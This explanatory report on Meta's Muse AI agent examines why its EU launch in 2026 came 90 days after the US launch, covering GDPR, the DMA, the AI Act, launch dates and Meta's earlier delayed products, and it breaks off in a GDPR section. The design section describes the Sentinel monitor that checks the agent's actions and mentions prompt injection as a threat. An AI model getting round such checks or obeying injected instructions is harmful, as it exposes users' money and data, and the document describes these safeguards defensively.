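# The delayed availability of Meta's Muse agent in the European Union in 2026

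## What is Muse, and who regulates it in the EU?

Muse is a personal AI agent from Meta, the company behind Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. It reads a person's mail, browses the web, and books and buys things for them. Meta opened it in the United States on 8 September 2026 and in Canada and the United Kingdom later that autumn. Muse reached the European Union on 7 December, 90 days after the American launch, when Meta published *Meet Muse* (2026) in its online newsroom.

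An AI agent uses tools and accounts to carry out tasks, whereas a chatbot only answers. SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy* gives the example of an email from a colleague. A chatbot can help word a reply. An agent can, at least in theory, read the message, work out what its user would want to say, and send the answer itself.

Meta offered Muse to people aged 18 and over through an iOS and Android app, the website muse.ai, and WhatsApp, where users can message it much as they would a friend. *Introducing Muse*, Meta's American launch post, describes tasks ranging from sending an email to selling a car for a better price or getting a bill lowered. Muse also makes unprompted suggestions, and might turn a recipe video that someone saved on Instagram into a shopping list.

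Muse launched with a free tier of up to 100 million tokens a week, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026). A token is the unit of text that AI models read and produce, roughly four characters long. An agent uses tokens on every web page and email it reads as well as on its replies. Heavier users could pay $20 or $100 a month. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* that the free tier should be enough for "the vast majority of users" and that the subscriptions help cover the cost of computing for the rest.

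### One task from start to finish

Suppose someone gets an email inviting them to a cousin's wedding in Denver and wants Muse to arrange the trip. The steps in this example follow the design that Meta and reporters described for the American version.

Muse needs access to the mailbox before it can act on the invitation. The user grants this through a Connector, a link between Muse and another service such as Gmail, and chooses whether Muse may only read the mail or also send messages in the user's name. The login details go into a secure store, where Muse can use them without seeing them. The same is true of any password the user types into Muse's browser. The user then asks, in the app or in WhatsApp, for a flight and a hotel for the dates in the cousin's email.

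That request goes to the user's Muse Secure VM. A virtual machine, or VM, is a computer that exists in software, so one physical server can host many of them. Meta gives each user a separate one in its cloud, isolated from other users' agents. There, Muse searches the mailbox for the date and place. It then opens a browser, which the user can watch, compares flights and fills in the booking forms. It keeps working after the user closes the app and contacts them when something changes or it needs a decision.

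Muse cannot freely reach the internet from the machine it runs on. A second agent on the same machine, the Sentinel, runs separately from Muse and checks whatever Muse tries to send out. It can allow an action, block it or refer it to the user. According to SiliconANGLE, the Sentinel looks for an existing policy that authorises the action, and if it finds none, the user gets a notification and has to approve or refuse. Permissions can be limited to one service, one transaction or a set period. Presumably, Muse could look up fares without asking the user but would need approval to buy the ticket.

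Meta executives told Axios that people who must approve every small step start to approve by reflex. Muse therefore requests approval for sensitive actions but carries out low-risk ones that the user has already authorised without asking again. Approval requests reach the user without passing through the AI model, which guards against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email for an agent to follow.

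Once the user approves the flight, Muse pays through Link, Stripe's payment service. Link creates a single-use card number to hide the user's real card details, and it adds free cover on eligible purchases for things like price drops and returns. If the user also wants Muse to tell the cousin they are coming, Muse needs permission to send mail as well as read it, and it checks with the user before sending the message. An audit trail shows everything Muse has done and what it plans to do next.

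### What Muse knows, and what Meta may do with it

To arrange a wedding trip, Muse needs little more than access to email and a means of payment. Broader use requires more access, and SiliconANGLE lists email, calendar, financial, health and fitness, and smart-home apps among its connections. These apps hold far more information about a person's life than Facebook or Instagram can access. Muse also keeps its own memory. In one of Meta's examples, it remembers the dietary restrictions of a user's friends before sending dinner party invitations. Those friends and the cousin whose email started the Denver trip may be non-users who have never agreed to anything. The user can tell Muse to forget something, and can limit or disconnect a Connector at any time.

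Both the data and the login details for connected services stay on the user's own virtual machine, which runs in Meta's cloud and is designed to keep out other users and outsiders. Meta's rules forbid its staff to look inside, but David Singleton, a vice president of engineering at Meta Superintelligence Labs, the unit that built Muse, acknowledged to *Wired* that the company technically could.

Meta responded by promising a second version, the Muse Confidential VM, for later in 2026. This version would encrypt the whole machine, including the user's conversations with Muse, with a key that only the user holds, so Meta could not access it. It would run in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that shields its contents even from the server's operator. Meta worked on it with Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messaging app Signal, and planned to let selected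 security firms inspect the source code regularly. The product that Americans received on 8 September included none of these measures.

Meta stated that Muse does not share a person's conversations, or the data on their machine, with the company's ad systems. Muse also carried no advertising. According to Fried's *Meta's new motto* (2026), Zuckerberg planned to make money from Muse by taking a small fee from transactions over time. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* cautioned that, until the confidential version arrives, the separation from advertising is a company policy that Meta can revoke and that nothing in the system's design enforces. This seems right, and it applies to any promise about data that Meta is technically able to read, but it is not evidence that Meta broke the promise.

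Using data to train a model is separate from using it to do a task. Muse has to read the cousin's email to book the flight, and that use ends with the booking. In training, a company uses data to adjust the AI model that serves everybody. At the American launch, the default setting allowed Meta to train its models on people's interactions with Muse, and users who objected had to find the setting and turn it off. Meta's own post mentioned that people could opt out, but not that training was on by default. It also didn't define "interactions", so readers could not tell whether the word covered only what users typed to Muse or also the text of emails Muse read while doing a task. Much of the later argument in Europe was about that difference.

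### Muse, Muse Spark and Meta AI

Meta has used the name Muse for several things, which makes the news coverage easy to misread. Muse alone is the agent. Muse Spark, which came first, is the AI model that powered the agent at launch. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Muse Spark was already running the Meta AI assistant, and described it as Meta's first reasoning model, one that works through a problem step by step and can change strategy when its first attempt fails.

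Muse Spark 1.3 came out on 2 September, six days before the agent. Wang said in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* that its improvements would help with personal agents that work around the clock. Newer models followed within weeks. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered the Muse Wonder family on 13 October, so it is safest to call Spark the model that Muse started with.

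Meta AI is the company's older assistant, a chatbot that people use through Facebook, Instagram or its own app. It had been available in the EU since March 2025, but the Muse agent was not available there in the autumn of 2026. Fried pointed out that some of the privacy protections Meta advertised for Muse did not extend to people using Meta AI in the company's other apps.

### The four bodies of EU law

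The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data in the EU since May 2018. Personal data is any information about an identifiable living person, and a company needs a legal ground, such as that person's consent, to use it. Every member state has its own data-protection regulator. When a company handles data across borders, the regulator in the country of its main EU establishment becomes the lead supervisory authority and runs the case. Meta's European headquarters are in Dublin, so its lead authority is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). Regulators in other countries can object to the DPC's draft decisions, and the European Data Protection Board, on which all the regulators sit, settles any remaining disagreement with a binding decision. The DPC can order a company to stop using data in a certain way and fine it up to 4% of its worldwide annual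 turnover. A company can normally launch a product without the DPC's approval, but it must consult the DPC first if its own assessment finds high risks that it cannot reduce.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) puts extra duties on gatekeepers, large platform companies that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated because so many businesses depend on them to reach customers. The Commission designated Meta in September 2023, three years before Muse appeared, for services that included Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. For example, a gatekeeper may not combine personal data from one of its designated services with data from its other services unless the user consents. National authorities can help to investigate, but only the Commission can find that a company has broken the DMA. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, or up to 20% for repeated breaches.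 In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million under the DMA for making users choose between paying for a subscription and agreeing to personalised advertising.

EU competition law is much older than the DMA and comes from the EU's founding treaties. It forbids agreements between companies that restrict competition, and it forbids companies that dominate a market from abusing that position. Dominance itself is lawful. An abuse case is slower to build than a DMA case because the authority must define a market and prove both dominance and abuse before it can permanently prohibit the conduct. During an investigation, it can impose interim measures, which are binding orders meant to prevent serious harm to competition. Both the Commission and the national competition authorities can enforce these rules against Meta, and the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

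The AI Act, the newest of the four, came into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It bans a handful of uses of AI, sets strict rules for "high-risk" uses such as sorting job applicants, and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. Makers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, must also meet further requirements, including technical documentation and a copyright policy. The AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises those makers. National authorities oversee most other AI systems, but the AI Office also has powers over a system when the same company built both it and the model it runs on, as Meta did with Muse and Muse Spark.

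Three of the four therefore lead mainly to the Commission in Brussels, and the GDPR leads to the DPC in Dublin.

### The EU, the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom

News reports often write "Europe" for three areas that differ in law. The EU has 27 member states, and all four bodies of law apply in each of them. The European Economic Area (EEA) adds Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which take part in the EU's single market without being EU members. A new EU law of this kind applies in those three countries only after a joint committee adds it to the EEA agreement, as it did with the GDPR in July 2018. This is why *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model* (2026) concerns companies for which the Data Protection Commission is the "EU/EEA Lead Supervisory Authority". The statement came out on 4 December, three days before Muse opened in the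 EU, and does not name the companies.

The United Kingdom left the EU in 2020, so Meta could launch Muse there without a decision from Irish or EU regulators. The UK kept the text of the GDPR as domestic law, known as the UK GDPR, and although it has since amended that text, its rules on personal data remain close to the EU's. The British regulator, the ICO, enforces them; it does not answer to the DPC and has no seat on the European Data Protection Board. In the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), its chief executive, Paul Arnold, assessed Muse only against UK data-protection law. The DMA and the AI Act do not apply to services offered in Britain. The UK has its own competition authority with powers over large technology companies, and it has no general law on AI.

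## Where could people use Muse between September and December 2026?

Meta opened Muse one market at a time, and the European Union was at least the sixth to get it.

| Market | Date in 2026 | Platforms | Days after the American launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 8 September | iOS, Android, web, WhatsApp | 0 |
| Canada | 18 September | Muse app, web | 10 |
| Singapore | by 28 October | – | 50 at most |
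| Australia | by 20 November | – | 73 at most |
| United Kingdom | 24 November | iOS, Android, web, WhatsApp | 77 |
| European Union | 7 December | iOS, Android, web, WhatsApp | 90 |

Muse became available in Canada on Friday 18 September 2026. Meta announced this on X at 3:12 p.m. Pacific time, according to Blake (2026), in *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Now Available in Canada*. In the same post, Meta asked "Where to next?" By 11 September, Alexandr Wang had already promised that Canada would get Muse "very soon", according to Vegvari (2026), in *Meta Says Its New Muse AI Agent Is Coming to Canada*. Blake mentions that Meta designed Muse to work through WhatsApp, but doesn't make clear whether Canadians could use it that way from the first day.

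The table's dates for Singapore and Australia are those of reports that Muse was already available there, so the actual launches may have been earlier. *Meta’s Muse AI agents are now available to users in Singapore* (Hutchinson, 2026), published on 28 October, described the Singapore launch as the next step in a plan to get billions of people using Meta's agents. On 8 October, the French technology site Clubic still described Muse as limited to the United States and Canada, so the Singapore launch probably happened between those two dates. The Australian date comes from *Meta Muse lands in a Chrome sidebar* (Constantin, 2026).

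### What "unavailable" meant in practice

A little over two hours after Meta published its American launch post, *Meta Just Launched Muse, a Personal AI Agent* (Quintet, 2026) warned Canadians that Muse was not listed in their App Store. The American store offered it as a free download with in-app purchases.

Apple and Google divide their app stores by country. Developers choose where to offer an app, and customers see the store of the country where they registered their account. The account matters more than the phone's location. The App Store therefore allowed an American on holiday in Rome to download Muse in October, but not an Italian visiting New York with an Italian account.

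Visitors could reach muse.ai without going through an app store, so Meta itself had to decide whom to let in. By 26 September, Maitre's *Muse n'est pas encore disponible en France* (2026), published by Clubic, was showing French readers a way around Meta's restriction. Some people in the EU therefore probably used Muse before December, even though it was "unavailable" there in the sense that Meta did not offer it.

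An app may be missing from a national store because the developer is waiting for a regulator, has not finished translating the product, or wants to start with a smaller market. Customers cannot tell which, so a missing listing does not by itself show that an app is banned. The Canadian store had the same gap for ten days.

Meta also required users to be at least 18, and it kept this age limit when it made Muse available in a new country. *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent in the UK* (Faisal, 2026) reported the limit for Britain, and *Meta Muse* (Schock, 2026) reported it for the EU.

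Availability could also differ by device within one country. On 18 September, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced Muse for Mac computers, with a waitlist open only to Americans. Qureshi (2026) reported in *Meta Launches Muse on macOS to Take on Apple Intelligence* that Canadians needed a workaround even to join the waitlist. About four hours after that article appeared, Meta opened Muse itself to Canada.

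### What Meta added while the EU waited

Meta kept adding to Muse during the 90 days, so people in the EU were missing out on more in November than in September.

On 29 September, eleven days after Muse became available in Canada, Meta made its first addition there, a version for small businesses. It could connect to a firm's Instagram and Facebook accounts, the online-shop platform Shopify and the accounting program QuickBooks, among other tools (Quintet, 2026, *Meta Launches Muse for Small Business in Canada*).

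The iPad app followed in early October. Clubic covered it on 8 October, day 30, under a headline about Europe having to wait longer. Ogouchi (2026), in *Muse de Meta passe à la vitesse supérieure*, reported that Muse had also gained functions, but that Meta still reserved it for the United States and Canada. The restriction covered the whole agent, so Europeans could not use the iPhone version either.

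A day later Begeek's *Meta lance Muse sur iPad à toute vitesse, bien plus vite qu’Instagram* (2026) named the new Connectors:

- Asana, for managing projects
- Dropbox, for storing files
- Canva and Figma, for design
- QuickBooks, for accounts
- Klaviyo, for marketing emails
- GitHub, for software code
- Zoom, for video calls
- Notion and Granola, for notes
- Meta's own advertising accounts

These are mostly work tools, and Begeek saw a clear focus on small companies. QuickBooks had already appeared in the Canadian business launch, so the tools on the list may have been added over several weeks rather than all at once with the iPad app. Connecting an advertising account lets a business use Muse to work with its own Meta campaigns.

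Shopping with Muse also expanded. Best Buy, Sephora, Walmart, Wayfair and Gap agreed to let Muse navigate their websites and complete purchases for users. These agreements matter because a shop's website may treat an agent as an ordinary bot and block it. Begeek reported that Meta said on 6 October that it was working with partners on an open standard to let personal agents identify themselves to businesses.

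Begeek also reported that Sensor Tower, a firm that measures the app market, estimated more than 6.6 million installations in the first month. *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Muse had passed 11 million users in the United States and Canada by 9 November. These figures don't give a growth rate, because the first counts installations and the second counts users, and one person may install the app on more than one device. They do show that Muse was well past a small trial by the time Meta took it to Europe.

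Spaces was the next large addition. A user describes a tool in the conversation, such as a Christmas present tracker or a wedding schedule, and Muse builds it. Muse then updates the tool automatically with information from the services the user has connected. In the wedding example from the previous section, the cousin who is getting married could ask for a guest list that updates as replies arrive in their mailbox.

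Loupia (2026) reported in Clubic on 8 November, day 61, that Europeans could not use Spaces (*Meta vous laisse ajouter vos propres outils à son application Muse*). Again there was no separate delay, because Spaces is part of Muse, which was not yet available in the EU. When Muse reached the EU 29 days later, Schock listed Spaces among its features.

By 20 November, Muse also ran in a sidebar in Google's Chrome browser, where people could give it a task without leaving the web page they were reading. Constantin reported that the sidebar had 200,000 users.

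Muse launched next in Britain, on 24 November. Ingham had written on 9 November that the launch was due within weeks. *Meta Brings Its Muse AI Agent to the UK* (Levytam, 2026) listed iOS, Android, the web and WhatsApp, along with support for local shops and travel services. Marks & Spencer, Sainsbury's and easyJet were among the companies connected from the first day, and Faisal wrote that support for Meta's AI glasses would follow in the coming months. *Meta expands Muse to the U.K* (Hutchinson, 2026) discussed the launch alongside continuing concerns about what user data the agent might access, and the ICO issued its own statement on the day of the launch.

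Meta's partnerships in Britain suggest a practical reason for opening countries one by one. An agent that buys things is less useful without local shops to buy from, and an agreement with Walmart does little for someone in Leeds. It is unknown how much the timetable depended on such agreements. Muse launched in Britain three days before the Black Friday sales on 27 November, and in the EU ten days after them.

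### 7 December

The launch was expected. A week earlier, on 30 November, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had confirmed that Meta had told the Commission Muse was coming. Schock stressed that the Commission had not approved it. The DPC's statement on AI agents followed on 4 December.

That day, the app appeared in European app stores before Meta announced anything. TestingCatalog, a site that tracks new software features, noticed it first. At 13:03 Central European Time, Techkoll's *Metas AI-agent Muse har dykt upp i appbutiker i EU* (2026) reported this to Swedish readers, cautioning that Meta had not named the countries or the price. An AI writes Techkoll's articles and an editor checks them. This one relied on other outlets, including a report by the Swedish business site Breakit that Muse was available in Sweden.

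At 14:00, Vegvari (2026) added in *Meta's Muse AI Agent Expands to the European Union* that users in Romania and Germany could see signs of the launch. Meta had still not confirmed the full list of European countries, subscription prices there, or whether the WhatsApp link worked throughout the EU.

Meta published its announcement at 15:00. Its opening examples of what Muse could help with were a ski weekend in the French Alps, clothes in Milan and handmade Christmas gifts in Berlin. Within minutes, *Meta's Muse AI Agent Arrives on the App Store in the EU* (Levytam, 2026) reported that the app was in the German, French and Italian App Stores, and *Meta Muse* (Hesse, 2026) reported the launch in Germany. Schock's summary of Meta's post, published at 15:20, made clear that users could chat with Muse in its own app or in WhatsApp.

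The first reports came about two hours before the announcement, probably just because a new app store listing takes time to spread. A company that wants people to be able to download an app when they read about it has to release it beforehand.

Reporters that afternoon had named five of the 27 member states: Romania, Germany, Sweden, France and Italy. The claim that Muse opened in the other 22 on the same day is based on Meta's own wording, "Now in the EU". There is no particular reason to doubt it, but nobody had checked the stores country by country.

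### Norway, Switzerland and everywhere else

It is unclear whether Muse also became available on 7 December in Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Switzerland. Meta announced the launch for the EU, and none of the four is a member. The GDPR also applies in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, so whatever Meta had done to comply with it would have served there too. This is a reason to expect a launch in those three countries, but it doesn't show that one happened. A launch in Switzerland is harder to infer because the country is outside the EEA and has its own data-protection law.

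The table may be missing one or two markets outside Europe, as news reports were careless about the smaller ones. Schock and Levytam wrote that the EU launch followed those in the United States and Britain, and Vegvari also mentioned Canada, but they all left out Singapore and Australia. If the six markets are the complete list, India, Japan, Brazil and all of Africa still didn't have Muse when the EU got it.

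Through September and at least the first week of October, Muse was officially available only in the United States and Canada, which have about 380 million inhabitants, less than 5% of the world's population. Singapore, Australia and Britain brought the total to about 485 million. The EU, with about 450 million, then almost doubled it in one day, to roughly 11% of the world's population. These figures include children, whom Meta did not allow to use Muse, but excluding them would not change the proportions much.

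In October, EU residents could not use Muse, and neither could nearly anyone else outside North America. The EU waited 90 days for access, 13 days longer than Britain, which waited 77. Australians may have waited as many as 73 days.

Meta did not open Muse in September in Australia or Singapore either, which are not subject to EU law, so a staggered launch would have kept the EU waiting for some time anyway. EU law may still have determined where the EU came in the launch order. The EU was by far the largest of the five markets that came after the United States, and a company that wanted users quickly would have had good reason to launch there early.

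## What reason did Meta give for the wait?

When Meta launched Muse in September, it didn't say why Europe had to wait or for how long, and early reports on the day of the EU launch cited no reason from the company. Some journalists pointed to EU regulation, but that was their own explanation. By contrast, Meta publicly blamed European laws or regulators when three earlier products, Threads, the Meta AI chatbot and a new generation of Llama models, failed to reach the EU on time.

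### What Meta said about Muse and Europe

In its launch post of 8 September, Meta wrote that Muse was "rolling out in the US" and named no other country. But it described Muse as built for "billions of people worldwide", so it clearly planned a wider launch.

In the same post, Meta promised the Muse Confidential VM for later in the year, and support for AI glasses and the payment service Shop Pay soon. But it gave no timetable for other countries, even for Canada, where Muse opened ten days later. Europe's absence from the post is therefore weak evidence of a special problem with Europe.

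Meta also did not publicly commit to an order of countries when it later hinted about Canada or when it asked on X where to go next.

The Commission, not Meta, publicly confirmed on 30 November that Muse was coming to the EU. *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν* (Κωστάκη, 2026), a Cyprus News Agency report, covered this and also said that the Commission was ready to accept commitments Meta had offered in an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on how online platforms handle illegal content and risks to their users. The shared date is the only sign of a bargain between Meta and the Commission, and a company does not have to settle an investigation under that law before it releases a different app.

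Neither the title nor the opening line of Meta's own announcement a week later mentioned the wait.

Meta did not give a reason where it would have been easiest to find. It may have explained the wait elsewhere, such as in an executive's interview, on a quarterly earnings call, or in a spokesperson's comment to one reporter that others did not pick up.

### Explanations from the press

Vegvari called the European launch noteworthy because of the regulatory scrutiny Meta faces in the region, but did not say what caused the wait. According to Techkoll, the Swedish site Breakit linked the wait to the EU's rules. Techkoll's summary cites no statement from Meta for this, so it is best read as Breakit's inference.

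The inference is reasonable given Meta's history, but the press has made similar ones on thin grounds. In 2024, OpenAI released a new ChatGPT voice feature later in the EU than elsewhere. Press reports attributed the delay to Article 5 of the AI Act, which prohibits certain systems that infer people's emotions. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) noted that this ban covers only workplaces and educational institutions, which left its connection to a consumer chatbot unclear. OpenAI also announced the EU release on 22 October 2024, before the ban took effect in February 2025. OpenAI's lawyers may have worried about Article 5 anyway, but its text did not require the delay.

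### Earlier products that reached the EU late

In four earlier cases, the company did name a cause.

| Product | Launch elsewhere | EU launch | Gap | Reason the company gave | Difference in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threads | 5 July 2023 | 14 December 2023 | 162 days | Complexity of complying with upcoming laws | People could browse without a profile |
| Meta AI | April 2024, in English | March 2025 | About 11 months | The DPC's request to delay training | Text chat only |
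| Multimodal Llama | September 2024 | Withheld | – | "Unpredictable" regulation | Licence excluded developers based in the EU |
| Siri AI | 2026 | Withheld in 2026 | – | The DMA | – |

Meta launched **Threads**, its rival to Twitter, in the United States, Britain and about 100 other countries in July 2023, but not in the EU. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, blamed the complexity of complying with laws that would take effect the next year. Most observers took this to mean the DMA's limits on combining data from different services, because people signed up to Threads with their Instagram accounts.

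The DMA did not change in the five months before Threads reached the EU. In September 2023, the Commission named the Meta services that the law covered. Meta also built a way to browse Threads without a profile during those months. Meta's duties under the DMA began only in March 2024, so Threads opened in the EU before Meta had to follow the rules that had apparently kept it out. The DMA never prohibited Threads, though it may well have affected the timing of the launch.

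Meta AI is the best-documented case and the one reporters most often simplified. Meta began offering the assistant in English in more than a dozen countries in April 2024, according to Thurrott's *Meta Delays the Launch of Meta AI in Europe*. Americans had had an early version since the previous autumn, so the European wait was about a year and a half if counted from that first release.

On Monday 10 June 2024, Meta announced that it would train Llama, the family of language models behind the assistant, on public posts by European users. Bloomberg (2024) reported that by Friday Meta had postponed the plan indefinitely at the DPC's request. Meta said in a statement, which Asharq Al-Awsat's *Meta Will Not Launch Meta AI in Europe for Now* carried from Reuters, that the DPC had asked it to delay training on public content that adults had shared on Facebook and Instagram. The DPC made the request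 on behalf of data-protection authorities across Europe.

The dispute was about consent. Meta planned to use the posts without asking people to opt in, according to Tech Monitor's *Privacy concerns prompt cancellation of Meta AI European launch*. Meta called the request "a step backwards for European innovation", while the DPC welcomed the pause.

The DPC had asked Meta to delay training a model, and Meta then decided to hold back the chatbot as well. According to The Decoder's *Meta is 'disappointed' that Meta AI can't launch in Europe*, Meta argued that without local data it could offer Europeans only "a second-rate experience". A model trained on little European writing may handle local idioms and references badly. But this was an argument about quality, and many later accounts didn't distinguish Meta's decision from the DPC's request. *Meta AI expands to Europe after regulatory delays*,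 for example, says the DPC halted the rollout.

Meta launched a text-only version of its Meta AI chatbot in the EU in March 2025, before it resumed the training. In a blog post, Meta wrote that the launch had taken "longer than we would have liked" and blamed Europe's "complex regulatory system". It announced in April that training on European posts would go ahead, and began on 27 May.

Two things had changed since the pause. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board advised that a company may, in some circumstances, train an AI model on personal data without consent. After talks with the DPC, Meta had also revised its plan to include clearer notices and a simpler objection form. Meta would train on adults' public posts and comments and their conversations with Meta AI, but not on private messages between people. A German consumer organisation sought an injunction, but a court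 in Cologne refused it four days before the training began.

Meta released the assistant about two months before it began the training it had described as necessary for a good one. Perhaps the models had improved enough in the meantime, or Meta no longer wanted to wait. Either way, the DPC's request explains the pause in training much better than it explains the whole eleven months without a chatbot.

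Meta had also paused its training in Britain, after the ICO raised concerns, but it resumed in September 2024 and launched Meta AI there in October, five months before the EU launch. Britain's data-protection law was almost the same as the EU's, so the difference in timing must come from how the regulators applied the law, how Meta expected them to apply it, or something unrelated to data protection.

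Multimodal Llama models work with images as well as text. In July 2024, Meta spokesperson Kate McLaughlin told The Verge that Meta would release such a model within months, but not in the EU, because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Aussiedlerbote's *Meta Is Keeping Its Next Big AI Update Out of the EU* compared the decision to a child taking its ball and going home. According to Taylor Wessing's more specific account, Meta linked the delay to GDPR compliance and DPC scrutiny.

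Meta used the licence to restrict its multimodal Llama models, giving no rights over them to people living in the EU or companies based there. Leaving them out of an app store would not have kept them out of Europe, because anyone can download Llama models. Text-only versions remained available. Meta put the same restriction in the Llama 4 licence in April 2025, a month after launching its chatbot in the EU.

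Meta's reason, that Europe was "unpredictable", is hard for outsiders to check. If a regulator asks for a pause, outsiders can see when the request ends. But no regulator had ruled against the Llama model, so there was no decision to reverse, and only Meta could say when Europe had become predictable enough.

The pattern extends beyond Meta. Apple withheld Siri AI from the EU in 2026 and named the DMA as the cause. The DMA requires Apple to open some iPhone functions to competitors, and Apple has argued for years that this puts users' privacy and security at risk. Complaints about late products were already familiar by June 2026, when Euronews published *The EU's DMA* (2026) under a headline about fines, delayed features and unclear benefits.

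Apple had given the same reason in 2024 for keeping Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, off iPhones in the EU. The Commission had designated the iPhone's operating system under the DMA but not the Mac's, and Europeans could use Apple Intelligence on a Mac months before they could use it on an iPhone. This is good evidence that the DMA affected the timing. But the iPhone update that brought Apple Intelligence to the EU in March 2025 also added French, German, Italian and Spanish, so translation could account for part of the wait.

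### Who is responsible for a late launch?

People who blame the rules can cite real effects, since the DPC asked Meta to stop training in 2024 and Meta changed Threads for Europe. A law can also delay a product it does not prohibit, because a company that is unsure how a regulator will interpret the GDPR may sensibly wait for a clearer answer rather than risk a large fine.

Critics reply that Meta needed time to adapt Muse because of its own design choices. The GDPR had applied for eight years when Meta released Muse, and the DMA had bound the company for two and a half. In their view, Meta could have built the agent for the strictest market first and offered the same version everywhere. Instead, it launched in the United States with training on users' interactions switched on by default, which was likely to cause trouble in Europe.

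This reply is convincing where the law was already clear, but less so for unsettled questions, such as what an agent may do with a message from someone who never agreed to use it. The DPC published its statement on AI agents only three days before the EU launch. Meta and the regulator share responsibility for that kind of wait, because the regulator decides how quickly to give guidance and the company decides whether to launch without it.

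A more suspicious reading is that companies delay products to press for looser rules. Withholding a popular product gives voters and politicians a reason to complain about a law they might otherwise ignore. There is evidence for this too. In September 2024, two months after McLaughlin's statement, Meta and other companies published an open letter calling for faster and more consistent decisions on AI and data in Europe. They warned that Europe would miss out on multimodal models in particular. A year later, Apple told the Commission that the EU should repeal the DMA, and cited delayed features as part of the harm the law had caused.

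These campaigns show that the companies used the delays, but not that they created them for that purpose. A company that sincerely believes a law is holding up its product would also complain about the law, and would probably use the product as its example.

Llama was free to download, so Meta lost little direct revenue by withholding it from European developers. Withholding Muse was more expensive, because Meta sold subscriptions and hoped to earn a fee on purchases, and every month of waiting gave competitors time to win over European users. This is slight evidence that the delay was not purely a tactic, since Meta would have needed to expect a lot from the politicians to justify the losses.

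A delay also puts little public pressure on anyone unless the company says who is to blame. Meta did so in 2024 with Meta AI and Llama, and again in March 2025, even as it launched the Meta AI chatbot. It could have done the same with Muse in September, but its launch post did not mention Europe. Meta may have pressed its case privately, and a company in talks with regulators has reasons to be polite in public. But there is much less evidence that Meta used Muse as leverage than that it used Llama that way.

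### The case for an ordinary staged rollout

Companies often open a new service country by country for reasons unrelated to regulators. They translate it, arrange payments, sign up local partners and add computers as the number of users grows. Meta also held other things back from countries outside the EU. According to Techkoll, the Muse Charm, a $299 physical product, was still on sale only in the United States on 7 December, and EU law cannot explain why it wasn't sold in Canada or the UK.

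The order of launches fits a language explanation. English is an official or main language in all five markets that had Muse before the EU. In most of the EU it is neither, and the EU has 24 official languages. The AI model could probably handle many of them, but Meta also had to prepare menus, approval requests, legal terms and customer support. Approval requests need accurate translation because users rely on them to decide whether Muse may spend their money.

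The translation explanation fits Ireland poorly, because Ireland is an English-speaking EU country and home to Meta's European headquarters. If translation had been the only obstacle, Meta could have launched Muse in Ireland at the same time as in the UK. It may have preferred a single launch for the whole EU, which is simpler to advertise and run. But the EU's shared law is one of the main reasons companies treat the 27 countries as one market.

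Levytam reported local support in Britain, which is direct evidence of partners there. The evidence for partners in the EU is weaker. Meta's announcement used European examples, but these don't show that Meta had agreements with businesses such as ski resorts. Payments are equally uncertain. The first reports gave no euro prices, but this proves little because companies commonly withhold prices until launch day.

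Computing capacity may have mattered more for Muse than for most apps, because every user needs a separate virtual machine. In early November, Muse had 11 million users in the United States and Canada, about 3% of the population. At the same rate, the EU would add roughly 13 million. Not all of those machines would be busy at once, but the estimate suggests that Meta had to be ready to double its capacity. The four markets that opened after the United States and before the EU have about 145 million inhabitants in total, less than a third of the EU's population. Opening smaller markets first is consistent with adding servers gradually, but also with wanting to find mistakes before they affected too many people.

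Capacity alone does not explain why the EU had to wait for a full launch, because Meta could have admitted Europeans gradually through a waitlist, as it did with Americans who wanted the Mac version.

Preparing for each country included legal work, so the ordinary explanation for the wait overlaps with the regulatory one. Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026) reports that Meta revised Muse's terms of use in talks with the Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's competition regulator, and that the regulator did not detail the changes. The ICO had also discussed data protection with Meta before the British launch. Politico found that the British terms gave consumers far more protection than the American ones and made Meta liable for more of Muse's mistakes (Bambridge, 2026, *Meta’s UK rollout for its Muse AI agent*).

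Britain is therefore a poor guide to how long Muse would have taken to arrive without regulators. Muse reached the EU only 13 days after Britain, compared with 162 days for Threads and five months for Meta AI. Either whatever kept Muse out of the EU also kept it out of Britain, or Meta resolved it at almost the same time.

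## What does EU data-protection law require of an agent that reads private messages?

An agent that reads email is harder to make compliant with the GDPR than most apps, because a mailbox holds other people's data as well as its owner's. Suppose Anna, who lives in the EU, connects her mailbox to Muse. Her friend Bruno, who does not use Muse, has written to her that he would like to join a weekend trip she is planning, but that his multiple sclerosis has got worse and he can no longer manage stairs. Anna asks Muse to find a hotel for the group.

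Muse has to read Bruno's email to do this. It may also store what he wrote and pass some of it to a hotel, and Meta may want to use the email to train models. Anna can agree to all of this for herself, but Bruno hasn't agreed to any of it and probably doesn't know that Muse is involved.

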